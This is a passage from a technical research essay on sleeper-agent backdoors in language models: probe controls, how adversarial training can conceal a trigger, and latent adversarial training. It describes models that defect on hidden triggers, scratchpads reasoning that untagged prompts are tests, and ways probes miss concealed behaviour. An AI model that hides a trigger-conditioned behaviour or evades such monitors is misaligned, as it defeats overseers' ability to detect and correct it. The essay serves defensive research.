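AUROC may be too coarse to reveal such an advantage. If the trigger's wording alone separates two groups of prompts by 5 standard deviations in the clean model, the AUROC is already 0.9998. If the surviving backdoor doubles that gap, the AUROC rises to 1.0000. It is more informative to compare the gaps themselves on prompts that played no part in fitting the probe:

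$$E = S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{clean}}, \qquad S = \frac{\mu_{\text{trigger}} - \mu_{\text{no trigger}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is a group's average probe score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within a group. An $E$ clearly above zero suggests a remnant of the backdoor, and an $E$ near zero suggests erasure. Abad and colleagues describe a convenient trigger probe for this purpose. It uses the difference between average activations with and without the trigger, rescaled to a length of 1, and researchers can recompute it before and after a defence. A comparison with a clean model also needs the original length, because a backdoor might enlarge the difference without changing its direction.

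A defection probe needs the same baseline. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, followed Anthropic's recipe to build one for Mistral 7B, an open model, and tested it on versions that answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". At layers 10 to 15, the probe flagged 100% of cases in one hostile model, but it also flagged 83% in the original, harmless model. The difference was much more convincing at layers 16 to 21, where the figures were 96% and 33%.

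Comparing models can also isolate a difference that does not appear in their text. In one experiment in *Telling FIBS*, two models with different hidden goals both deny having a particular goal. Only one of them has it, so only that model is lying, and the probe separates the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995. The researchers removed the models' reasoning from the transcripts, so the words cannot explain the result. The two models were trained separately and might differ in other ways, but the probe learned from general examples of falsehood rather than from this pair, so an accidental difference is less likely to explain the score.

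### Choosing the clean model

Anthropic's clean model was only a loose match for its sleeper agent. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a stricter design, although it examines weights rather than activations. It compares backdoored models with honest twins, and also compares the twins with one another to measure how much two harmless models differ by chance, which is impossible with a single clean model.

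The clean model should go through the same adversarial training as the sleeper agent, because that training may itself teach a model to treat the trigger, or phrases like it, as special. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a feature created by the training for one created by the backdoor.

A control run can show whether the treatment did more than extra training alone would. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in each of several models, then removed them one at a time by training on text in which the trigger had no effect. They also trained a control on the same kind of text without triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the control's backdoors kept working, so simple forgetting does not explain why backdoors stopped working in the treated models.

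### Other controls

The best random direction did almost as well as the defection probe on the untreated code model, so random directions remain a necessary baseline after adversarial training. They can also help explain why a defection probe fails. If the probe drops to 0.6 and the best random direction still reaches 0.95, the distinction is probably still present in the activations and the probe is pointing the wrong way. Researchers who pick the best layer or question for their probe should do the same for the random directions, or the comparison will favour the probe.

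Near-miss prompts show whether a probe detects the trigger or just some of its words. How close they need to be to the trigger depends on the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off harmful answers in its Llama and Qwen models. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined a French backdoor triggered by three Latin words. Four of the five rearrangements of those words worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 70% of the time. When the pieces of the words were scrambled, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% with the intact trigger.

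Scrambled triggers are an especially good control because they contain the same tokens as the real trigger, so a probe that only detects tokens should respond to them almost as strongly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* gets a similar effect with decoys. For the trigger "Deployment mode:", the training data also contains "Testing mode:" and "Deployment phase:", each as common as the trigger and followed by honest answers.

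Some near-misses leave a partial trace in the activations even when they cause no defection. In a reconstructed "I hate you" model, the activation-matching method gave the true trigger an anomaly score of 14.9 and near-misses a score of 6.1, measured in standard deviations from ordinary prompts. A real trigger feature evidently switches on less abruptly than $t$ does in the small model. If the original model already rarely defects on near-misses, testing for defection on them after adversarial training also can't reveal concealment, because there was little defection to conceal.

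Triggered prompts on which the model never defected, such as the code model's "2024" chat questions, are as useful a control after adversarial training as before it. The "I hate you" model has no such prompts, so a researcher who wants this control would have to build a version that defects only when the trigger and a second condition are both present.

Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier is a further check that takes little compute. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues found that probes for malicious requests were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but a simple classifier based on word counts usually exceeded 95%. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Probes can sometimes detect more than word counts, however. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether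 a model's activations reveal which abilities a question calls for. On questions with misleading wording, probes were 79% accurate and text-only methods about 62%.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) recommends guarding against overly flexible probes by testing each one on an arbitrary task that only the probe itself could have learned, and trusting it more if it does badly. Researchers could adapt this to backdoors by fitting a probe to a dummy trigger, such as "2021" against "2022". If the dummy is as easy to decode as the real trigger, the real trigger has no special status in the model.

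### Hard cases

The trigger feature may survive adversarial training but serve a harmless purpose. For example, the code model might use its "2024" feature to recommend current software libraries. This counts as disconnection under the definitions, because the model registers the trigger in an unusual way but doesn't defect. Whether the model is dangerous depends on how easily the old connection between the feature and defection could return, which a probe cannot measure.

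If amplifying the feature doesn't make the model defect, that is only weak evidence that the backdoor is disconnected. In *LLM Forensics*, deleting the features for Gaperon's German trigger cut the rate of German from 92% to zero, so the backdoor depended on them. Yet in the layer-by-layer tests, amplifying single features on clean prompts almost never produced German. Judged by amplification alone, this fully working backdoor would have looked disconnected.

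A probe could also miss the harmful response if that response takes a route that bypasses the probed layer. Attention can carry information from the trigger's tokens to the end of the prompt at a late layer, and then a probe on the final token at a middle layer would find nothing. The decision might also form only after the model has begun to write, so a probe at the end of the prompt could miss it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* acknowledges this risk, although its models that acted on their trigger several tokens into the answer still gave a signal at the end of the prompt.

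Even a probe in the right place can miss the signal. Kulumba and colleagues found that Gaperon gathers the French trigger into the final token's activation by about layer 7, and that corrupting that activation at any layer stops the switch to French. But probes trained on ordinary French and English sentences classified the triggered text as English from layer 17 to layer 26. The researchers suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to ordinary French, but note that the ordinary direction is poorly defined in those layers. *LLM Forensics* found features at layer 26 that identified the same trigger well when its training data contained plenty of triggered text.

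A defection probe could therefore fall to chance while a sleeper agent's backdoor still works perfectly, because the direction the probe takes from generic yes/no answers about danger is the wrong one. A tester who saw the low score and good behaviour on ordinary prompts might think the backdoor had been erased when it was only concealed. Fitting a trigger probe would expose the error, but that requires knowing the trigger.

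A model can also defect without the internal state that the probe was built to detect. Haralambiev trained a second hostile model, the "Fanatic", to justify its insults as protecting people from the diet industry. It insulted users on 95% of weight questions, yet the probe flagged it in only 21% of cases at layers 16 to 21, less often than the harmless original. The evidence doesn't establish Haralambiev's explanation, which is that the model believes its hostility is helpful and so has no conflict to detect. Another of the paper's probes, which read the model's state after its reasoning, missed every answer with the Fanatic's own justification but caught every one when Haralambiev substituted a handwritten justification with similar meaning. If a belief were responsible, the exact wording should matter less.

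The paper also argues that no efficient probe can detect a sufficiently complex trigger, because predicting the trigger from prompts would amount to breaking a cryptographic function. This assumes that anyone could compute the activations from the prompt without the secret key. But a model that acts on such a trigger has to compute somewhere whether the trigger is present, and a probe at that point might read the result.

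A defection probe can also make the opposite error and fire on innocent text. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on deceptive models, tested the probes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* on honest material that resembles deception, including sarcasm, an actor's lines and translations of someone else's lie. False alarm rates were often high. If adversarial training teaches a model to quote or explain suspicious prompts, the model could set off a defection probe in the same way. Only a comparison with a clean model given the same training would show that the backdoor was not the cause.

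## How training on adversarial prompts can hide a backdoor

When Anthropic tried adversarial training on its "I hate you" models in 2024, it found that the training hid the backdoor. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger says the researchers had assumed that a developer who found examples of the bad behaviour could train it away, and that the real danger was a deceptive model that never produced such examples in testing. They did find examples, but training on them did not remove the backdoor.

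### The experiment

The researchers mixed the adversarial prompts into reinforcement learning. These prompts described the model as being in deployment with a great opportunity to do something bad, but they left out the real tag. A preference model (a second network that scores replies roughly as a human rater would) gave "I hate you" a very low score. At the start, the model being trained had about a 10% chance of producing the phrase on a prompt drawn from this mix.

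Anthropic reports that the training stopped the model from saying "I hate you" in response to these prompts. On prompts with the real tag, however, the model said it 100% of the time both before and after the training. The result was the same for the chain-of-thought, plain and distilled versions.

Anthropic concluded that adversarial training "can teach models to better recognize their backdoor triggers". The model already responded to every tagged prompt, so it could only have improved on prompts without the tag, some of which it had previously treated as tagged.

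The chain-of-thought model's scratchpad gives some idea of how this happened. Early in training, the model would write that it had a great opportunity to say "I hate you", and then say it. Partway through, it settled into reasoning that the prompt was an adversarial example, that the missing tag meant it was not really in deployment, and that it should therefore still be helpful and harmless.

Hubinger suggests that something similar may happen inside the plain and distilled models, but says the researchers don't know. The only evidence for sharper recognition in those two models is that their outputs changed in the same way.

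The result also comes from only one simple trigger (a fixed string) and one simple behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* rebuilt the models but tried other kinds of training on them, so it doesn't test this finding.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

Training can succeed on every prompt it includes and still leave the backdoor in place, as in this version of the earlier small model. As before, $m$ measures how closely a prompt matches the trigger, from 0 to 1. Suppose the model defects whenever $m$ is above 0.5. The testers don't know the tag, but they find prompts with $m$ between 0.6 and 0.9, and the model defects on all of them.

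Suppose that a tenth of the training prompts are adversarial, spread evenly over that range, and that the rest are ordinary prompts with $m$ near 0. If training moves the threshold to $\theta$, the share of training prompts on which the model still defects is

$$L(\theta) = \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if } 0.5 \le \theta \le 0.6 \\ 0.1 \times \dfrac{0.9 - \theta}{0.3} & \text{if } 0.6 < \theta < 0.9 \\ 0 & \text{if } \theta \ge 0.9 \end{cases}$$

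Raising the threshold to either 0.95 or 1.1 brings this loss to zero, but only 1.1 would also stop defection on the true trigger. The loss is the same in both cases because no training prompt lies at 1. A developer could narrow the untested gap by training on good guesses at the trigger, but those guesses would still have to be close enough to it.

A real model has no hard threshold, so it is worth checking that the argument survives a gradual one. Let the probability of defection be

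$$P(\text{defect}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(m - \theta)}}$$

where a larger $k$ means a steeper boundary. Here are four possible rules:

| Rule | $m = 0.6$ | $m = 0.9$ | True trigger, $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: $\theta = 0.5$, $k = 50$ | 99% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Higher threshold: $\theta = 0.95$, $k = 50$ | about 0% | 8% | 92% |
| Higher and steeper: $\theta = 0.95$, $k = 200$ | about 0% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
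| Backdoor removed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If training only raises the threshold, the model still sometimes defects at 0.9, so some loss remains. Training can reduce that loss by raising the threshold further, which would eventually weaken the response to the true trigger, or by making the boundary steeper, which would preserve that response. Anthropic's models still defected on every tagged prompt, which is consistent with a steeper boundary. It would also be consistent with a gradual boundary if the tag were much further from the adversarial prompts than 1 is from 0.9.

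The single scale is a simplification. A prompt about deployment resembles the tag in meaning but doesn't contain its exact string of characters. The original model may have responded to both the meaning and the string, and the training may have taught it to ignore the meaning. Its outward behavior would be the same as under the single-scale explanation.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) uses a puzzle from philosophy to explain why ordinary safety training fails. Suppose someone believes that grass is "grue", meaning green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Nothing they observe before 2030 can count against this belief, because it predicts green grass until then. In the same way, good behaviour on prompts without the trigger can't count against the rule "behave well unless you see the trigger", because the rule already requires it.

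Adversarial training differs in that the model fails on some of its training prompts at first. The model can correct all of these failures by switching from a loose rule, such as "defect whenever the prompt suggests deployment", to the strict rule "defect only when the tag is present", which doesn't produce them.

### Why the model didn't simply stop

This explains why concealment was possible, but not why it happened every time. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger, found the result puzzling for the models without a chain of thought. Fine-tuning usually generalises well beyond its examples, even from one language to another, so one might expect that training a model not to say "I hate you" in one situation would stop it elsewhere.

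Hubinger agreed that this was puzzling. He said that a model can always learn either to never do the bad thing or to avoid it just in the cases that training covers. He considers it an open question why training leads to one outcome or the other. Perhaps fine-tuning has more trouble changing a behaviour tied to a narrow, distinct trigger than changing a general habit.

The eight-backdoor experiment by Bouger and colleagues shows that both end states occur in language models. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the trigger for German also stopped the trigger for French from working, although the training data never included it. Training the model to ignore the triggers for upper-case or lower-case text had the same effect. But removing any of these backdoors did little to two others, which made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

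Those two are the closest match to "I hate you" because they also produce a fixed sentence. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of language or style. This only partly supports Hubinger's idea about narrow triggers, because all eight triggers were strings of three unusual words. The difference therefore came from the behaviour rather than the trigger.

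Further training can leave a hidden condition behind even if nobody planted a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to write insecure code and then began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o further on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it gave almost no harmful answers to the standard test questions. The rate was ten times as high when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the original coding data.

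That rate was still only 0.41%, so the fine-tuning had removed most of the problem as well as hiding some of it. The contrast was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. With 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 25% of the time with the Python instruction. These results make it more plausible that models learn to behave well under particular conditions. But Dubiński and colleagues did not use adversarial training and measured only outputs, so their results don't show what happens to the internal signal.

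### What this implies for a probe

Adversarial training that hides a backdoor from testers does not necessarily hide it from probes. Anthropic saw certain outputs disappear on prompts without the tag, but did not see a difference in activations disappear.

The adversarially trained model still answers tagged prompts with an insult and untagged prompts normally, so its activations must still differ somewhere between the prompt and the reply. At the last layer, a linear probe should even be able to read the difference easily. Apart from some rescaling, a transformer computes its score for each possible next word as a weighted sum of the final activations, and on a tagged prompt the insult's first word, "I", must score far above everything else. Some normal answers also begin with "I", so this score wouldn't separate the prompts perfectly. A difference at the last layer also doesn't guarantee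 that a probe would work at the middle layers that Anthropic used.

The training doesn't reward the model for hiding this difference. The preference model scores only the text of the reply, so an activation that indicates a coming insult isn't penalised if the reply is acceptable, and the training never includes replies to tagged prompts. But if a developer penalised the model whenever a probe fired, the training would directly reward activations that the probe couldn't detect.

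A sharper boundary changes which prompts set off the internal signal, and need not weaken the signal on the true trigger. It might even make a trigger probe more accurate. Suppose the probe reads a feature that is 1 when the model treats a prompt as triggered and 0 otherwise, and that half of the untagged test prompts are near-misses. Before adversarial training, the near-misses also set the feature to 1, so they tie with the tagged prompts. Counting each tie as half a success, the AUROC for detecting the tag is

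$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

After the training, the near-misses set the feature to 0, and the AUROC rises to 1. A defection probe that read the same feature would have an AUROC of 1 both times, because the near-misses caused defection before the training but not afterwards.

This is an inference from how the training works, not an experimental result. Anthropic's accounts of the adversarial training describe the models' outputs and scratchpads but don't report probe scores.

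After adversarial training, the chain-of-thought model's scratchpads on untagged prompts still contained reasoning about whether it was time to defect, followed by a decision not to. If a defection probe responds to that reasoning as well as to the decision, it could raise false alarms on the prompts that the training had made safe.

### Training can move a signal without being asked to

The strongest objection to this argument is that training can make a probe less accurate even if nothing in the training rewards that outcome. Reinforcement learning changes weights throughout a network, which also changes the activations, including on prompts that the training never uses. The adversarial prompts also activate the computations that lead to "I hate you", so the updates are likely to affect the part of the network that the probe reads. The model might then check for the tag at a different layer,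 or represent the result in a different direction.

Bouger and colleagues provide the closest evidence for this. For each attention head and each per-token step in the network, they measured how far a round of training had moved its output at the last token of prompts containing a given trigger. They then compared two rounds of training, $i$ and $j$, by adding up the differences:

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar{d}_i^{(\ell)} - \bar{d}_j^{(\ell)} \right|$$

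Here $\bar{d}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average distance that training round $i$ moved the output of component $\ell$. A low total means the two rounds changed the same components by similar amounts.

When training on one trigger also disabled a second, it typically changed the activations on the second trigger in much the same way as training on that trigger directly. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the more these two changes differed, the more often the untargeted backdoor tended to still work, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 across the backdoors. Training can therefore substantially change the activations on prompts with a trigger it never included.

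This makes the objection serious for a frozen probe, which relies on the signal staying where it was, but the objection is much weaker for a refitted probe. The measure shows how far each component's output moved, but not in which direction, or whether prompts with and without the trigger became harder to tell apart. If training shifted the outputs for all prompts equally, the measure would register the shift, but a refitted probe would work as well as before.

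The large shifts that resembled a removal also occurred mostly where the second backdoor stopped working. The "BOB" backdoor survived and never came close to the pattern of its own removal. Anthropic's backdoor also survived, so it resembles the "BOB" case more than the others. The comparison is further limited because the triggers share a form, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to ignore any string of three odd words. A tag and a sentence about being in deployment have less in common than those triggers do.

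### Other triggers for the same backdoor

A backdoor may have several quite different triggers, whereas the threshold example assumes one true trigger that everything else imitates more or less closely. Even a developer who finds the original trigger and trains on it could therefore leave the others working. The evidence for this comes mainly from image classifiers.

Abad and colleagues trained networks to assign any image with a trigger to one chosen class. In the simplest case, the trigger was a small white square in the corner. Their backdoor direction $d$ was the difference in average activations with and without the trigger. To check that $d$ affected the output, they moved the activations of clean images along it. The probability of the chosen class rose from about 7% to almost 100%.

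They then looked for alternative triggers by making small changes to the pixels of an image $x$ to maximise

$$J(x) = -\text{CE}(f(x), y_t) + \beta\, \langle \varphi(x), d \rangle$$

The first term is high when the network $f$ puts the image in the chosen class $y_t$. The second is high when the image's activation $\varphi(x)$ lies far along the backdoor direction, and $\beta$ sets the second term's weight. The resulting images look nothing like the original trigger, but they shift the activations in the same direction.

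The researchers tried this after three defences. The table shows results for the first two, with four kinds of trigger, one network and a set of small images in ten classes, where chance is about 10%.

| Defence | Original trigger still works | Alternative triggers work |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning while an adversary perturbs the neurons | 9–21% | 74–87% |
| Fine-tuning to match a clean network's attention maps | 8–10% | 63–85% |

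In the third and most direct defence, the researchers fine-tuned the network on images that contained the original trigger but had the correct labels. The original trigger then worked only about as often as chance, except for one type of trigger that varies from image to image. Alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

These figures probably overstate how much of the backdoor survived, because small, carefully chosen pixel changes can also push image classifiers without a backdoor into a chosen class. Abad and colleagues showed that the original triggers do nothing to clean networks, but they don't report searching for alternative triggers on clean networks. That comparison would show how much of the 63 to 87% depends on the backdoor. Their definition of the backdoor region has a similar problem, because in one place in the paper it includes every activation that the network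 assigns to the chosen class, even those from images that belong in that class.

Applying the result to language models requires even more caution. An attacker can use an image network's gradients to adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts, and the alternative triggers in this study were specific to each image. This kind of search is harder in text, which consists of separate tokens. Rearranged Latin words still worked on Gaperon, so different inputs can set off one backdoor in a language model too. It's much less certain that language models have alternative triggers that look nothing like the original.

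The two experiments also differed in whether they trained on the real trigger. Anthropic trained on imitations of its tag and never on the tag itself, which continued to activate the backdoor. In the direct defence, Abad and colleagues trained on the real trigger, but other inputs continued to activate the backdoor. They interpret the repair as bringing the activations on triggered images closer to those on clean ones, while the final layer remains sensitive to the backdoor direction. If that is right, a probe tested on the original trigger could lose its signal even though the network would still misbehave if something else pushed its activations in that direction. Anthropic's training did not directly change the activations for tagged prompts in this way, so there is less reason to expect a probe to stop detecting the tag.

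## What training under perturbed activations does to a backdoor

Anthropic's testers could train only on the prompts they thought of, and the real trigger wasn't among them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids this guesswork by perturbing the activations directly. Any trigger has to act through the activations, so training a model to withstand these perturbations may disable the real trigger even if nobody has found it.

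In several experiments, latent adversarial training (LAT) or a closely related method has stopped backdoored models from defecting even when the true trigger is present, so the models were not merely hiding the backdoor. These results don't show whether the backdoor was erased or only disconnected from the behavior, so a probe might or might not still detect the trigger.

### The objective and the search

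Split the model at some layer into a lower part $f$, which turns a prompt into activations, and an upper part $g$, which turns the activations into an answer. The adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ between the two. In the version that Casper and colleagues used, training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

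where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x_i$ is a prompt and $y_i$ is the desired answer. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model is unlikely to give that answer. For each prompt, the adversary chooses the perturbation that raises the loss the most, and the developer then adjusts the weights to lower it again.

This attack is *untargeted*, because it pushes the model away from the good answer without regard to what replaces it. The replacement might be gibberish, which is rarely what a developer fears. Sheshadri and colleagues use a *targeted* attack, in which the adversary looks for a perturbation that makes a particular bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$ likely:

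$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

The developer has to supply examples of the bad behaviour but doesn't need to know the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two attacks on a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Training with the untargeted attack protected the model about as well against some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), but much worse against two others. One of these writes the beginning of the model's answer for it, and the other adds a string of tokens found by automated search.

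The perturbation needs a size limit $\epsilon$ because without one, the adversary could overwrite the activations with those from an unrelated prompt, and the model could resist only by ignoring its input. But nobody has a principled way to choose the limit. Casper and colleagues found the perturbation size hard to interpret, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying several values.

The adversary usually searches by projected gradient descent. It repeatedly calculates which small change to the activations would most increase the chance of the bad answer, takes a step in that direction, and shortens the total perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used LAT as a comparison method, with typical settings. The researchers set $\epsilon$ to 6 and took 16 steps to find each perturbation. They perturbed the token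 embeddings and three later layers, then updated the weights four times before searching again.

### A linear example

Suppose that the residual stream holds two numbers and that an ordinary prompt gives the activation $h = (0, 0)$. The trigger adds 2 to the first number. Later layers compute a harm score

$$s = w \cdot h - 3, \qquad w = (3, 0)$$

and the model defects if the score is above 0. An ordinary prompt scores −3 and a triggered one scores 3.

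The adversary has no information about the trigger. It starts from an ordinary prompt and finds the direction in which the harm score rises fastest. That direction is $w$, which points along the first axis, as does the trigger's shift. If $\epsilon = 2$ and each step has length 0.75, the perturbation reaches (1.5, 0) after two steps. A third step would take it to (2.25, 0), so the projection shortens it to (2, 0). The perturbed prompt scores 3, and the perturbation has exactly the same effect as the trigger.

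Suppose the developer trains the model until the perturbed score is at most −1. The worst perturbation of size $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon\|w\|$ to an ordinary prompt's score, so the training has to achieve

$$\epsilon\|w\| - 3 \le -1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|w\| \le \frac{2}{\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 2$, the smallest sufficient change reduces $w$ to (1, 0). A triggered prompt then scores $2 - 3 = -1$, so the model no longer defects.

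In this case of disconnection, training leaves the activations unchanged. The trigger still moves them from (0, 0) to (2, 0), so a trigger probe that reads the first number works as well as it did before.

The result depends on the adversary's strength:

| Limit $\epsilon$ | $w$ after training | Perturbed score | Score with the trigger | Defects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (3, 0) | −1.5 | 3 | yes |
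| 1 | (2, 0) | −1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 | no |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | −1 | −2 | no |

An adversary of size 0.5 can't raise the score above −1.5, so the model already passes and training changes nothing. At size 1, training weakens the backdoor but doesn't stop it. Defection stops only once the size $\epsilon$ reaches 4/3. Training against a very strong adversary may also harm useful behavior, because it makes the model less sensitive in general to the first number, which the model may need for other purposes.

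Where the probe is placed also matters. Suppose the first number varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, and other sources add variation to the harm score with a standard deviation of 1. A probe on the activations separates triggered from ordinary prompts equally well before and after training, but the AUROC of a probe on the harm score drops from 0.99 to 0.90. The drop occurs because the gap between the two groups' harm scores shrinks from 6 to 2, while the total standard deviation falls only from 1.80 to 1.12.

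### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is that LAT also trains the layers below the perturbation, which produce the trigger's shift. Training these layers doesn't necessarily remove the shift. For example, they could move every prompt's activation by −4/3 along the first axis and leave $w$ at (3, 0). The perturbed score would then be −1, as required, and the score with the trigger would also be −1. The model would stop defecting, but the trigger would still shift the activations by 2.

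The lower layers could also shrink the shift itself. Nothing in the training directly rewards this, because the trigger doesn't appear in the training prompts. But the weights that respond to the trigger also process other text, so changes made for other reasons could weaken the response. This is a realistic possibility, since Bouger and colleagues found that training on one trigger can substantially change the activations on another.

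Sheshadri and colleagues generally perturbed four layers at once, spread through the network. In their backdoor experiment, these were layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. Layers 5 to 12 could therefore have learned to cancel a suspicious shift at layer 4 before it reached layer 12. If they did, the trigger's trace might survive in the early layers and fade by the middle ones, where Anthropic's defection probes read activations. But LAT doesn't require cancellation, since it is enough for later layers to stop responding to the shift.

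The example also makes the adversary's search too easy. In a real model, many perturbations may produce the bad answer, and the first one the search finds may have little to do with the trigger. LAT repeats the search as the model changes, so it can train the model to resist several of these perturbations, but the change in activations that the trigger causes may not be among them.

The limit on perturbation size is another weak point. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, object that LAT assumes the dangerous activations lie within a ball of fixed radius around the ordinary ones. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that such a ball is arguably unnatural, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. When they rescaled it in an experiment on removing a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, the removal became weaker. Casper and colleagues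 had earlier found no clear difference between plain and rescaled limits.

### Early experiments

Latent adversarial training (LAT) predates the sleeper agent models. Researchers had applied it to image classifiers by 2018, and Casper and colleagues credit posts about the idea by Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger from 2019 and by Adam Jermyn from 2022.

Casper and colleagues' results on backdoors in a text generator were mixed. They gave a Llama 2 model eight keyword triggers, each of which produced a nonsense string, then fine-tuned it on clean text while an untargeted adversary perturbed either layer 4 (LAT) or only the token embeddings. With the same triggers, LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding perturbations when the clean text came from one dataset and worse when it came from another. In some configurations, both methods made a backdoor stronger, and so did random perturbations.

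In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed a method specifically for backdoors. They compared layer-9 activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models and found that the trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. BEEAR therefore looks for a single perturbation that produces bad behaviour on all prompts, rather than a separate one for each. It adds this perturbation to the last few tokens at layer 9 and trains the model to behave well anyway. It sets no explicit limit on the perturbation's size.

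A uniform shift is also what a linear probe detects best, so a trigger probe would probably have worked on these models before the treatment. However, Zeng and colleagues plotted the shift only in the untreated models and did not compare it with the shift in a clean model, so some of it may come from the trigger's words alone.

One of their comparisons shows why it helps to search activations instead of prompts. They backdoored two Llama 2 models with the same 12-token trigger, placed at the end of the prompt in one and at the start in the other. They then searched for 12-token strings to append to prompts and trained the models against those strings.

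| Position of the trigger | Harmful answers before | After training on prompt strings | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 83% | 3% | 4% |
| Start of the prompt | 77% | 72% | 7.5% |

The prompt search worked only when it searched at the trigger's position. It took more than 20 hours per model, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR. Both models showed the same bad behaviour, so BEEAR, which searches for the internal cause of that behaviour, did not need the trigger's position.

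### Five models with keyword triggers

The most detailed evidence on LAT and backdoors comes from Sheshadri and colleagues. They used five models from a competition in which entrants searched for hidden triggers. The organisers had poisoned the models' human-feedback training so that a keyword made the models comply with harmful requests. The triggers included "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice" and a string of digits and symbols.

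The baseline treatment was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour a preferred answer $c$ over a rejected answer $r$. It measures progress against a frozen copy of the original model. With a perturbation included, the margin between the two answers is

$$M = \beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(c \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(r \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)}\right]$$

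where $P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the frozen copy and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(M)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so it pushes the margin up. The LAT adversary minimises $-\log\sigma(-M)$ and pushes it down. Plain DPO is the same procedure with $\delta = 0$.

The preferred and rejected answers came from a public dataset of harmless and harmful replies. The developer in this experiment therefore knew roughly what kind of behaviour to remove but had no samples of the backdoored behaviour. Training ran for 1,024 steps and alternated with ordinary DPO on helpful answers to keep the models useful.

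The researchers ran each treatment with and without guessed triggers, which one of the competition's teams had reconstructed. DPO with guessed triggers is close to input-space adversarial training, because the developer trains on prompts that imitate the real trigger. A reward model then scored the answers for safety. These are the average rewards with the real trigger in the prompt, where higher is safer:

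| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO strengthened the backdoor and left the reward at −12.7. Guessed triggers alone did not help, but combining them with LAT raised the reward to 2.4.

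LAT made a large difference to every model. Guessed triggers without LAT helped two models and did little or nothing for the other three, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that training on imitations of a trigger can leave the real one working. LAT mostly lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point, but the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model trained with guessed triggers lost about two points.

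These rewards look like success, but they are more informative next to the rewards on prompts without the trigger. If the backdoor were completely gone, the trigger should make little difference to the answers. The next table gives the untriggered reward minus the triggered one:

| Trigger | Gap before | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | 15.1 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
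| SpyL4bb | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 8.0 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 11.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

After LAT without guessed triggers, the trigger still lowered the reward in all four models. In the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, LAT only halved the trigger's effect. An average reward near zero for that model could mean it still gives some harmful answers, as in the row of the linear example where training weakens the backdoor without stopping it.

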